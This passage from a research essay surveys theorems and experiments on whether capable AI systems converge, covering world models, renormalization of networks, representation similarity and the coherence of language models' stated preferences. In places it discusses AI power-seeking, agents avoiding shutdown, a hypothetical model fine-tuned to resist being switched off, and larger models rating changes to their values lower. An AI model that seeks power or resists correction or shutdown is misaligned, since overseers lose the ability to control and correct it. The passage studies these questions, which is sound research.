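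The essay supports this with a toy model from an earlier paper on learned optimization. Training has P units of effort to divide among N environments. Building a search procedure that is worth x units in every environment costs f(x), so each environment gets

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and a procedure that adds 5 units in every environment uses 500 of it. With ten environments, each gets 100 units without the procedure and 55 with it. With a thousand environments, each gets 1 unit without it and 5.5 with it. The procedure becomes worthwhile above 100 environments. The model assumes that every environment needs a completely different policy, which overstates the pressure toward the procedure when one trick works in many environments.

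A follow-up, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, adds that the search must use some measure of success, and that this measure is the system's utility function. The essay is highly speculative by its own description, and treating the measure as a utility function is its weakest step. A route planner searches for the fastest way to whatever address someone types in. It has a measure of success for each trip, but no goal that carries over to the next. Diverse training could likewise produce a general search procedure that takes its goals from instructions.

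### How to recover a world model from choices

More recent theorems show what an agent must know to be competent, and they are much more precise. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can perform a task well under a large enough range of changes to that environment. For example, someone who uses a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella does well until somebody jams the needle. To cope with that change, they must know that the weather moves the needle, not the reverse. The result holds regardless of the agent's training or architecture.

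Richens, Abel and colleagues vary the goal instead of the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomize. Its goals are sequences of steps, or choices between such sequences, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They do not assume that the agent has coherent preferences.

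The term "world model" is loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things. Here it means a set of estimates, one for each probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ that satisfies

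|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. Reducing the error tenfold requires an agent that can handle goals about a hundred times as deep. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, must handle goals about nine times as deep to guarantee the 0.07 bound.

The proof provides a way to extract the estimate. Suppose that a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time, and an outsider wants to recover this number from the robot's choices:

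1. Give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. If its first move is to the left, it must then push the door 20 times and have it open at most k times. If its first move is to the right, the door must open more than k times.
2. Start with k = 0 and raise it by one each time, watching only the robot's first move.
3. Record the value of k at which the robot first goes left.

The door has a 42% chance of opening at most five times and a 61% chance of opening at most six times, so the best possible robot switches at k = 6. The estimate is then (6 − ½)/20, which is 0.275. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch at 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.225 and 0.325. The outsider can make this estimate without inspecting the robot's internals or watching it push the door.

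The theorem does not cover short-sighted agents, which care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which of two levers is more likely to open a door, but not how likely either one is. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot infer anything about any particular probability from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. For example, if every action in an environment has the same effects, all choices are equally good, so the agent's choices are compatible with any effects.

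They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still worked, and its average error for the deepest goals fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. But these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model an agent already has, but it isn't evidence that networks trained without an explicit model develop one.

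The theorem proves only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, as Richens and colleagues say explicitly. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would also determine the probabilities, even though it does no planning.

### Extensions and criticism from 2026

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent is competent at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is less than optimal and its choices depend only on its goal and the current state, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth, because small errors accumulate. An agent that does 1% worse than the best agent at each step has 37% of the best agent's chance of completing 100 steps, and less than 1% of the best agent's chance of completing 500.

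This undercuts one of Richens and colleagues' conclusions, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an extremely accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Few real agents could keep their failure rate below a fixed limit as the goals got deeper. The bound for any particular depth still holds, and its proof requires competence at only a small set of goals.

Lu and colleagues instead check one transition at a time, and guarantee accuracy only where the agent passes. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions where the agent had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door, but often got stuck in loops on its way to the pen and paper. But the check requires the transition's true probability or a good estimate of it, so an auditor must already understand that part of the world.

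*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average over many tests and allows agents to randomize. It also shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a guard sees a closed door and must bet on whether anyone is inside. The chance that someone is inside is 90% if somebody went in earlier and 10% if everybody left. A guard who doesn't remember which happened must bet the same way in both cases and will be right half the time, averaged over the two, while a guard who remembers will be right 90% of the time. An agent that performs well must therefore remember the difference.

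Nayebi uses this to show that if two agents approach perfect performance on the same tests, and neither remembers anything those tests don't require, their memories match up to a relabeling. Of the results in this section, this one comes closest to showing that different systems are the same internally. But it rules out by assumption every difference that the tests don't check. Real networks may keep plenty of information they don't need, and agents that face different tests may need different memories.

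*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that randomize or see only part of their environment, if δ is below one half. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to hidden states and have no deadline, so the agent can choose its first move well, then act at random and eventually succeed without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know anything about the hidden world. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

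Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the original theorem uses unnatural goals, such as having a door open at most six times in twenty. They instead consider an agent that is optimal for a single reward function and calculate how much its policy reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. For any reward function that isn't constant, the policy reveals n log₂ m bits, which is exactly the amount of information needed to write the policy down. The proof relies on a symmetry, as the power-seeking theorems do. If every environment is equally likely at first, swapping the effects of different actions shows that every policy is equally likely to be the best one.

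With 20 states and five actions, the policy contains about 46 bits of information, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that does one thing perfectly may therefore contain very little information about its world. Only a general agent needs a detailed model, so a capable but specialized system could do without one.

### Shared knowledge and separate goals

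For world models, the four questions about a class have good answers. The members of the class are agents that perform well enough on a specified set of goals, and their policies all encode the same facts about the environment. Architecture and training don't matter because the proofs refer only to the agent's choices. The results depend on the depth of the goals, the failure rate, what the agent can observe and which tasks it has to perform. The theorems also give the rate at which the estimates improve, which claims about AI usually lack. The idealized agent is the member of the class with a failure rate of zero.

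Competent agents agree about the door because it opens 30% of the time. Physicists explain critical exponents differently, by averaging over the differences between systems and showing that they shrink. The explanation from competence shows that the agents' agreement isn't a coincidence, and it may be all we need to predict what capable systems know. But it doesn't tell us whether a particular kind of training will produce a competent agent.

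The theorems also assume coherence rather than prove it, and they assume it only for goals that somebody has assigned. An agent that completes a hundred steps in order has to stay on task, which is the sort of coherence Carlsmith requires, but here staying on task is part of what competence means. An agent that pursues any goal it receives could be perfectly coherent within each task and have no lasting goals of its own.

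An accurate world model doesn't determine a system's goals or whether it seeks power. A pharmacist and a poisoner, for example, may know the same facts about doses but use them for different purposes. In the theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues, the agent is given its goals from outside, so we can't use the result to predict which goals a trained system will pursue when its instructions leave room for choice.

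World models still matter to power-seeking, because an agent can't plan to gain power unless it can foresee how to get it and what it would be good for. Krakovna and Kramar's agents had more reason to avoid shutdown when they gave more weight to the distant future, and agents need accurate world models to complete long sequences of steps. Training general systems for longer tasks should therefore make them better at finding routes to power, whether or not they are inclined to take those routes.

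## Learning curves and representations shared by different neural networks

The theorems about world models assume that a network is competent and don't explain how it became so. Other researchers study networks directly, comparing how quickly they learn and how they represent their inputs, and a few use renormalization to do so. Their work is the closest thing in AI to the physics of universality, though it concerns learning and prediction rather than coherence or power-seeking.

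### Very wide networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which training adjusts, and adds up the results. The weights start out random, so in a wide network each neuron's total is a sum of many random numbers and roughly follows a bell curve. If we let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity, we can describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one.

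Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, although nobody has proved this or stated it precisely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this idea to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many molecules and then apply to a real tank of gas.

Learning in the infinite-width limit no longer depends on individual neurons, but it still depends on architecture. In the first version of this limit that theorists studied, called the lazy regime, each weight barely changes during training, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. One function, the neural tangent kernel, then governs learning. It measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. The kernel depends on the architecture, so two infinitely wide networks of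 different designs can still learn differently.

If the final layer's starting weights are much smaller, the network's weights have to move further, and the network develops new internal features. This is the rich regime. Changing the scale of the output can be enough to determine which of the two regimes a network enters, even a small one. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its neurons grew and lined up with the three they were imitating. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the error still fell. Someone who knew only the architecture and the data could not have predicted which would happen.

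Very deep networks also have more than one limit, depending on whether theorists divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root. Transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, so a claim about what networks do "in the limit" needs to specify which one.

### Renormalizing a simple network

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from the lazy limit and study networks slightly away from it. Their main example is a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, with a single number as output. Training reduces the squared error, with a penalty on large weights and some random noise, and continues until the distribution of outputs stops changing.

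A magnet has neighboring atoms to average over, but a network's output has no such spatial arrangement, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues break the output into patterns, or modes. They order the modes by how strongly an untrained network's outputs vary along each one. The variance of mode k falls as a power law, λ_k ∝ k^−(1+α), as it approximately does for many real data sets. The function the network has to learn also follows a power law, and its squared size in mode k is proportional to k^−(1+β).

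Let P be the number of training examples and κ the noise level. On average, the network learns a fraction

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of mode k. It learns the strongest modes almost completely, learns half of the mode where λ_k equals κ/P, and hardly learns the weakest ones. More data moves this boundary outward. If α is 0.2, ten times as many examples allow the network to learn about 6.8 times as many modes.

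The renormalization procedure then has three steps:

1. Remove the weakest modes and work out how they affected the others.
2. Relabel the remaining modes so that they fill the original range.
3. Repeat until only the learnable modes are left.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues use this procedure to follow a perturbation, a term in the equations proportional to the fourth power of the error. The term can represent the effect of finite width or a different way of scoring errors. In a magnet, a perturbation near a fixed point grows or shrinks at a single rate, but here different parts of its effect change at different rates. When the range of modes shrinks by a factor of ℓ, the effect is multiplied by between ℓ^(2β−1) and ℓ^(2β). The researchers call this range of exponents a scaling interval. The perturbation is clearly relevant if the whole interval is above zero and clearly irrelevant if the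 whole interval is below zero. With β = 1.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so halving the range of modes multiplies the effect by between 2.6 and 5.3.

They find that most natural perturbations are relevant, meaning that differences between networks grow as the procedure removes modes. This growth works against universality, but it is limited because the procedure stops at the boundary of what the network can learn. More data pushes that boundary outward and leaves fewer modes to remove, so the differences grow less. Two networks that differ noticeably when data is scarce therefore become more alike as data increases, and both approach the infinitely wide network, which is the theory's fixed point.

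The theory also predicts that these differences disappear slowly. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, as in the paper's numerical example, the formulas imply that the slowest correction shrinks, relative to the main part of the error, as the inverse sixth root of the number of examples. Halving its relative size would take 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the corrections may be significant for any realistic amount of data.

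The theory also allows architecture to matter. Even with unlimited data, the rate at which error falls depends on α, which depends on both the data and the architecture. α acts somewhat like the number of dimensions of a magnet, in that magnets with different numbers of dimensions belong to different universality classes. So the theory shows that some effects of finite width fade, but not that networks with different designs share an exponent.

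It also does not reproduce the Wilson–Fisher type of fixed point, which gives the three-dimensional Ising model its exponents. The equations for the network depend explicitly on how far the averaging has gone, so no description with interactions stays the same as the averaging continues.

The theory does make successful predictions in simulations. Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated a system with 1,000 training examples and used their equations to calculate how to adjust the settings of another system with 500. The two systems then had the same error, suitably scaled, on the modes they shared.

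The theory is far from describing a language model. Its calculation assumes strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its training examples closely, and ignores random differences between training sets. Under these assumptions, the theory predicts the same error on training examples as on new ones, so it can't describe a network that memorizes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues say that similar derivations apply to convolutional networks and transformers, but leave the comparison with real networks' learning curves to future work. Even a perfect match would only concern how error falls with more data, because the theory doesn't model a network that chooses actions.

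### How loss falls with scale

Engineers have measured learning curves for much larger networks. They usually measure loss, or prediction error. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Simon and colleagues report that, within an architectural family, the final loss follows power laws in the computing power used for training, the amount of data and the size of the network.

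Small differences between exponents have larger effects as the amount of data grows. If one family's loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, and another's to the power −0.05, a thousandfold increase in data reduces the first family's loss to 50% of its original value and the second's to 71%.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues see a hint of universality in how well these laws hold when the architecture or training algorithm changes. Simon and colleagues are more cautious about the exponents. Theorists have tried to derive them from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, from power laws in the structure of the task, and from the way networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. But the exponents may also depend on details of the architecture and the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights. Despite some recent progress, theorists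 still can't reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

The caution seems right to me, because a power law alone is weak evidence of a universality class. The eight-vertex model also follows power laws, but its exponents aren't fixed. Physicists can calculate the Ising exponents before measuring a new fluid, whereas engineers generally have to measure a model family's exponents on small models before extrapolating to large ones. Such a forecast can help a company decide how big a model to train, but it relies on regularity within one family, like predicting xenon's behavior from earlier measurements of xenon.

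### What different architectures have in common

There is better evidence that architecture is irrelevant to one feature of training. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When researchers trained three architectures on a set of small photographs, using all the examples at every step, the sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η.

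In a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, and the size of this multiplier exceeds 1 when s is greater than 2/η. If η is 0.02, the critical curvature is 100. At a curvature of 90 the multiplier is −0.8, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. At 110 the multiplier is −1.2, and they swing further away with every step. In a real network the landscape is not exactly this shape, and the swings push the weights toward flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down to about 2/η.

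Typical networks trained by this method share a sharpness near 2/η. The learning rate affects that value but the architecture doesn't, because the argument depends only on curvature and step size. The rise in sharpness toward this limit remains unexplained in general, since theorists have proved it only for simplified networks without nonlinear neurons. The theory is also less complete for training with small random batches of examples or adaptive optimizers, which much practical training uses.

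Simon and colleagues give further examples of what they call universal phenomena. Convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly at recognizing images when they have similar computing power, amounts of data and training recipes. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Given the same starting noise, diffusion models with different architectures produce nearly identical images. These models included a transformer and U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again.

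These models agree output by output, which is stronger evidence than equal performance, since two students can both score 80% on an exam while getting different questions wrong. A diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly could only reproduce the images in it. How a model generalizes beyond those images depends partly on its own tendencies, so the agreement suggests that the architectures share some of these. Theorists have predicted the behavior of diffusion models quite accurately by assuming that the models favor local structure and adapt to the geometry of images.

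Training data still explain much of the similarity between these diffusion models. The models learn to recover the same kind of image from noise, and the data largely determine what counts as a good output. Simon and colleagues suggest that shared behavior may often originate in the data. Images and sounds have similar statistics at different scales, for example, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. They also mention convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems evolve similar solutions, as a possible alternative to the analogy with renormalization. Convergent evolution fits the diffusion models better, because nobody has shown how averaging would remove the differences between a transformer and a U-Net.

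### Whether representations converge

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers computes from that input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive.

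Different networks use different numbers of neurons, so we can't compare their lists of activations directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model represents similarly. They gave photographs to a vision model and the photographs' captions to a language model. For each photograph and its caption, they found the k other pairs with the closest representations in each model. The score is the fraction of these neighbors that the two models share, averaged over all pairs.

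Huh and colleagues found that better language models had representations more like those of vision models, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images. The similarity was greater for larger vision models. Other researchers have found similarities between networks trained on different sets of images or for different tasks, and in some cases between individual neurons.

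Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that part of the apparent trend comes from how researchers measured it. Some measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of items, so wider models can look more alike by chance. Deeper models can too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so the highest score that arises by chance tends to be higher for the deeper models.

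To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items, so that a photograph of a horse might be paired with a caption about soup. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times. This gives a threshold c that unrelated representations rarely exceed. If the original score T is above it, the calibrated score is (T − c)/(1 − c), and otherwise it is zero. With invented numbers, the correction can remove an apparent trend:

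| Model | Original score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Larger | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.118 |

After this correction, the trend toward greater similarity largely disappeared for several measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. It remained for measures based on shared neighbors, which chance affects much less. For ten neighbors among 1,001 items, unrelated representations score 0.01 on average. But the distances to those neighbors did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which things are near one another.

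*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures of overall shape are global and depend on distances or other numerical relations. Either difference might have made the trend disappear.

They separate the two with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It connects all n items with n − 1 links, chosen to make the total length as short as possible, and some of these links join clusters that are far apart. The score is the fraction of links that two models have in common. After the same kind of correction, this score also generally rose as models grew, so the convergence is not limited to close neighbors.

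You et al. then gave each shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. As they made this penalty stricter, similarity fell and the trend flattened, both for neighbors and for wires. A 1% disagreement about length reduces a link's credit to about 0.37 at the middle setting and almost to zero at the strictest, so low scores at these settings are expected. The trend's gradual weakening at both scales is more informative. The pattern also appeared with a different way of measuring distance and in models of video and text.

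The evidence that networks converge on which things are related is therefore stronger than the evidence that they converge on exact distances. Networks could still form a universality class, since fluids share critical exponents even though their critical temperatures differ widely. But physicists have a theory that explains why fluids share the exponents and not the temperatures. With neural networks, researchers have found what converges by trying one measure after another, and a new measure could change the conclusion again. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the full range of settings in which representations converge.

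Theorists can explain a shared geometry in one case. Near the end of training, a network that sorts images into categories often places all the images of a category close together and spaces the categories equally. Three categories form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have derived this arrangement from a commonly used scoring rule combined with a small penalty on large weights, so the training objective, rather than capability alone, accounts for the shared shape.

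### Why networks may have no suitable fixed point

Greenspan and colleagues want to use renormalization to find out which details inside a network can safely be ignored. They describe the lazy regime as one universality class, but they don't assume that ordinary networks belong to such classes, partly because of the averaging procedure.

A physicist averaging over a magnet knows which atoms are close together and what it means to view the magnet more coarsely. For a language model, "coarser" could mean looking at longer stretches of text or keeping only the strongest modes of a kernel, and the two need not agree. "Close together" could refer to adjacent words, documents on similar subjects, or similar patterns of activity inside the network. If researchers choose these definitions badly, averaging can produce a description more complicated than the original. Physicists also use units of length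 or energy to decide how to rescale after each round of averaging, but a network's numbers have no units, and nobody knows what principle should replace them.

Greenspan and colleagues also treat width, learning rate and data set size as settings that select a broad regime, not as directions in which to average. Training a larger network is therefore no substitute for averaging. A theorist can connect these settings to averaging, as Peraza Coppola and colleagues do when they use the amount of data to decide where averaging stops, but must justify the connection.

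Even with a good way to average, many different networks might not flow to the same fixed point, because there is no fundamental reason why the space of networks should have the structure found in physics. Repeated averaging could also go too far and leave only noise. Greenspan and colleagues would therefore stop averaging at the scale of the behavior they want to understand, so a network's important variables could differ from one behavior to another.

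There may also be too many relevant variables to check. An Ising magnet has only two, so it is easy to say what puts it near its critical point. Greenspan and colleagues expect that networks may need descriptions with many dimensions even at a coarse level. If a class had thousands of relevant variables, a researcher would have to check thousands of conditions before using one member to predict another. It's also unclear how near a network must be to a fixed point to count as a member, and whether it would remain a member after further training, including the post-training that every commercial language model goes through.

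Some variables could be misleading even in a successful theory. Physicists call a variable dangerously irrelevant if its effect shrinks under averaging but it still determines something important at large scales. For example, restricting the clock hands to five directions does not change the exponents but matters well below the critical temperature. Similarly, a detail of a network could have no effect on most measurements but still matter for a rare, harmful action.

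Networks may still have universality even without a known reason to expect fixed points, and the result about sharpness didn't need a fixed point. Greenspan and colleagues show only that the conclusion can't be borrowed from physics without an argument about networks themselves. They hope eventually to prove that changing a network's irrelevant details can't alter a chosen behavior by more than a stated amount, and they expect the first proofs to cover only toy models. Even the universality they hope to test would apply only within a fixed family of models, which is much narrower than a class containing both transformers and expected-utility maximizers.

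### From shared knowledge to shared aims

The networks in these studies mostly share representations of things that their data determine. Photographs and captions both contain evidence that horses resemble donkeys more than cars, so a vision model and a language model can both learn this. Human writing also contains evidence about what people want, but people want different things. A model that predicts the writing of both a monk and a stockbroker has to represent the aims of both, regardless of which aims, if any, it acts on.

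Loss is a poor guide to whether models behave alike because it averages over everything they read. If a model's willingness to seek power affects one word in a million, and two models give that word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average losses differ by only about 2 millionths (using natural logarithms), which is too little to see on a learning curve. Simon and colleagues deliberately look for laws about averages, which are the easiest quantities to predict, while Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees about the worst case. Questions about power-seeking are mostly about the worst case, because one successful attempt could matter more than a million ordinary conversations.

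Two networks with similar representations may still behave differently. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, which is additional training of an existing language model, takes place in something close to the lazy regime, where a network's internal representations hardly change while its outputs can change a great deal. If so, a company could fine-tune one copy of a model to accept being switched off and another to resist, and both copies might still place nearly all the same items near one another. A researcher who compared only those placements could find the copies almost identical, and would have to observe their choices to tell them apart. Longer post-training may alter the representations more.

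## Whether language models' stated preferences become more coherent with scale

Two studies asked language models to choose between outcomes and reached opposite conclusions about coherence. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reused some of the same outcomes and found considerable incoherence even in very capable models, with no clear improvement from scale. In both studies, preferring an outcome means only picking it when asked.

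### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They presented two at a time as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and required a one-letter answer. This is a forced choice, since "no preference" isn't an allowed answer. They tested 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

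They then fitted a utility model to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.2, the kayak has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the fall in poverty 84% of the time.

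The utility model fitted to the language models' stated preferences can fail, unlike a utility function over complete histories, which Shah pointed out can be found for any behavior. The fitted model gives each outcome only one mean and one variance, and these have to predict choices that were not used in the fitting. The predictions became steadily more accurate with scale.

Preference cycles, like the tea drinker's, also became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The largest models did so in less than 1%. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also gave more decisive answers, and their utilities for gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

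Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models generally had more similar utilities, even across model families. They measured this by the cosine similarity between models' lists of utilities, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They suspect that overlapping training data is a major cause. Some of the agreement is also unsurprising, as *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about a later experiment, notes that models' preferences were generally similar and mostly sensible, such as favoring more lives saved over fewer.

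### Power and changes to a model's values

The results on power are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, separating coercive power, which relies on physical force, from non-coercive power. They measured how strongly these scores correlated with each model's utilities.

| Measure | Change as models became more capable |
|---|---|
| Preference for non-coercive power | Moderate, with no trend up or down |
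| Preference for coercive power | Fell, and most larger models were strongly averse to it |
| Acceptance of having their values changed | Fell |

A few models kept a high preference for coercive power even at high levels of capability.

For the last measure, the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. For instance, if a model preferred curing a disease to receiving a kayak, it would prefer the kayak in the described future. More capable models tended to rate such a future lower when they held the original preference more strongly. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

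If capable systems formed a class with the idealized agent, we might expect coherence and power-seeking to rise together. Here, coherence rose, but the preference for non-coercive power stayed level and the preference for coercive power fell. Only the larger models' lower acceptance of changes to their values fits Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will guard their goals. So the larger models could form a class based on coherence without forming a class of power-seekers. A coherent agent can consistently dislike power, and post-training may have taught these models to dislike the coercive kind.

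The test also does not match the theory's prediction that an agent will seek power as a means to its goals, because the researchers measured how much models liked outcomes that involve power. A program whose only goal is to prove theorems might give a low rating to becoming a company's chief executive and still take over a data center if this helped with a proof. Mazeika and colleagues separately tested whether models value things as means. In 20 small scenarios, larger models' utilities for a starting point depended more closely on the outcomes it was likely to lead to. This suggests that the models can value steps toward an outcome, but the scenarios did not test whether they would seek power for that reason.

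Some of the trends may come from more consistent answers rather than changed attitudes. If a small model answers almost at random, its utilities will hardly correlate with anything, including how severe a reversal of its preferences would be. More consistent answers would reveal a dislike of reversals that was already there. The same effect could partly explain the growing similarity between models.

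### Ladders of graded outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues reasoned that someone who prefers A to B should usually also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set into ladders of seven versions each, ordered from worst to best with the original in the middle. A ladder about being given an apartment, for example, might run from a damp room to a luxurious penthouse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people checked them. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judge whether the steps were in a clear order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

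They compared every version with the same 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, where a win rate is the share of answers that favored the ladder's outcome over the statement. Each model therefore produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if it never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues give these examples:

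| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Failing curve | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because the model picks the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth, although the fifth is better.

The main comparison used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and on. With reasoning on, a model works through the question in writing before it answers. The researchers also asked the models to compare the versions within each ladder directly.

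| GPT-5.4 model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on | Correct direct comparisons, off | Correct direct comparisons, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

Reasoning raised the share of passing curves at every size, and Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it. Mini did better than the standard model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.

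In the GPT-5.4 family, then, more capable models are not steadily more consistent. This counts against the convergence that a universality claim needs, though three models from one company are a small sample. Other models don't show a steady trend either. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the standard GPT-5.4 with it. Reasoning doesn't always help either. One version of GLM-4.5 scored 79.5% without reasoning and 70.7% with it.

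### How both studies can be right

Strict monotonicity is much harder to satisfy than transitivity. If a model picks an apartment over a kayak 90% of the time, and a better apartment over the same kayak 85% of the time, its curve fails. But it still usually prefers both apartments to the kayak, so there is no cycle. One small dip anywhere in the seven steps makes a curve fail. If dips at different steps were independent, a pass rate of 74.3% would mean a dip at only about 5% of steps, and 41.3% would mean about 14%.

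Chance can also produce dips. A model whose true win rates exactly match the passing curve above would still fail more than half the time if its 20 answers to each question were independent. Chance probably matters less in the actual experiment, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model tend to repeat its most likely answer.

The studies also differ in how hard the choices are. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three from very diverse outcomes, including an asteroid impact and a gift of $10. Even a somewhat erratic model will order most of these sets consistently. Neighboring steps on a ladder are much closer together, so small inconsistencies show up. The GPT-5.4 models' direct comparisons support this explanation, since their accuracy rises with size in both settings. Larger models were better at recognizing which of two versions was preferable, but not always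 at applying that order when they compared the versions with something else.

The two studies also cover different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues included models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A trend can be clear across that range even if it stops or reverses among the most capable models.

Strict monotonicity has its own weakness, because a flat curve passes. If a model prefers the kayak to every apartment from the damp room to the penthouse, all seven win rates are zero and the curve never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its win rates rose significantly along the ladder in only 58.0% of cases, so at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant rise. By contrast, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed a significant rise in 86.1% of cases but passed in only 25.3%. A good test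 of coherence would have to distinguish a model that consistently ranks the kayak first from one that ignores the apartment's quality.

The two studies suggest that models above a modest level of capability have a consistent broad order of preference, which earlier and smaller models often lacked. But the evidence doesn't show that finer inconsistencies disappear as models become more capable.

### What a forced choice can hide

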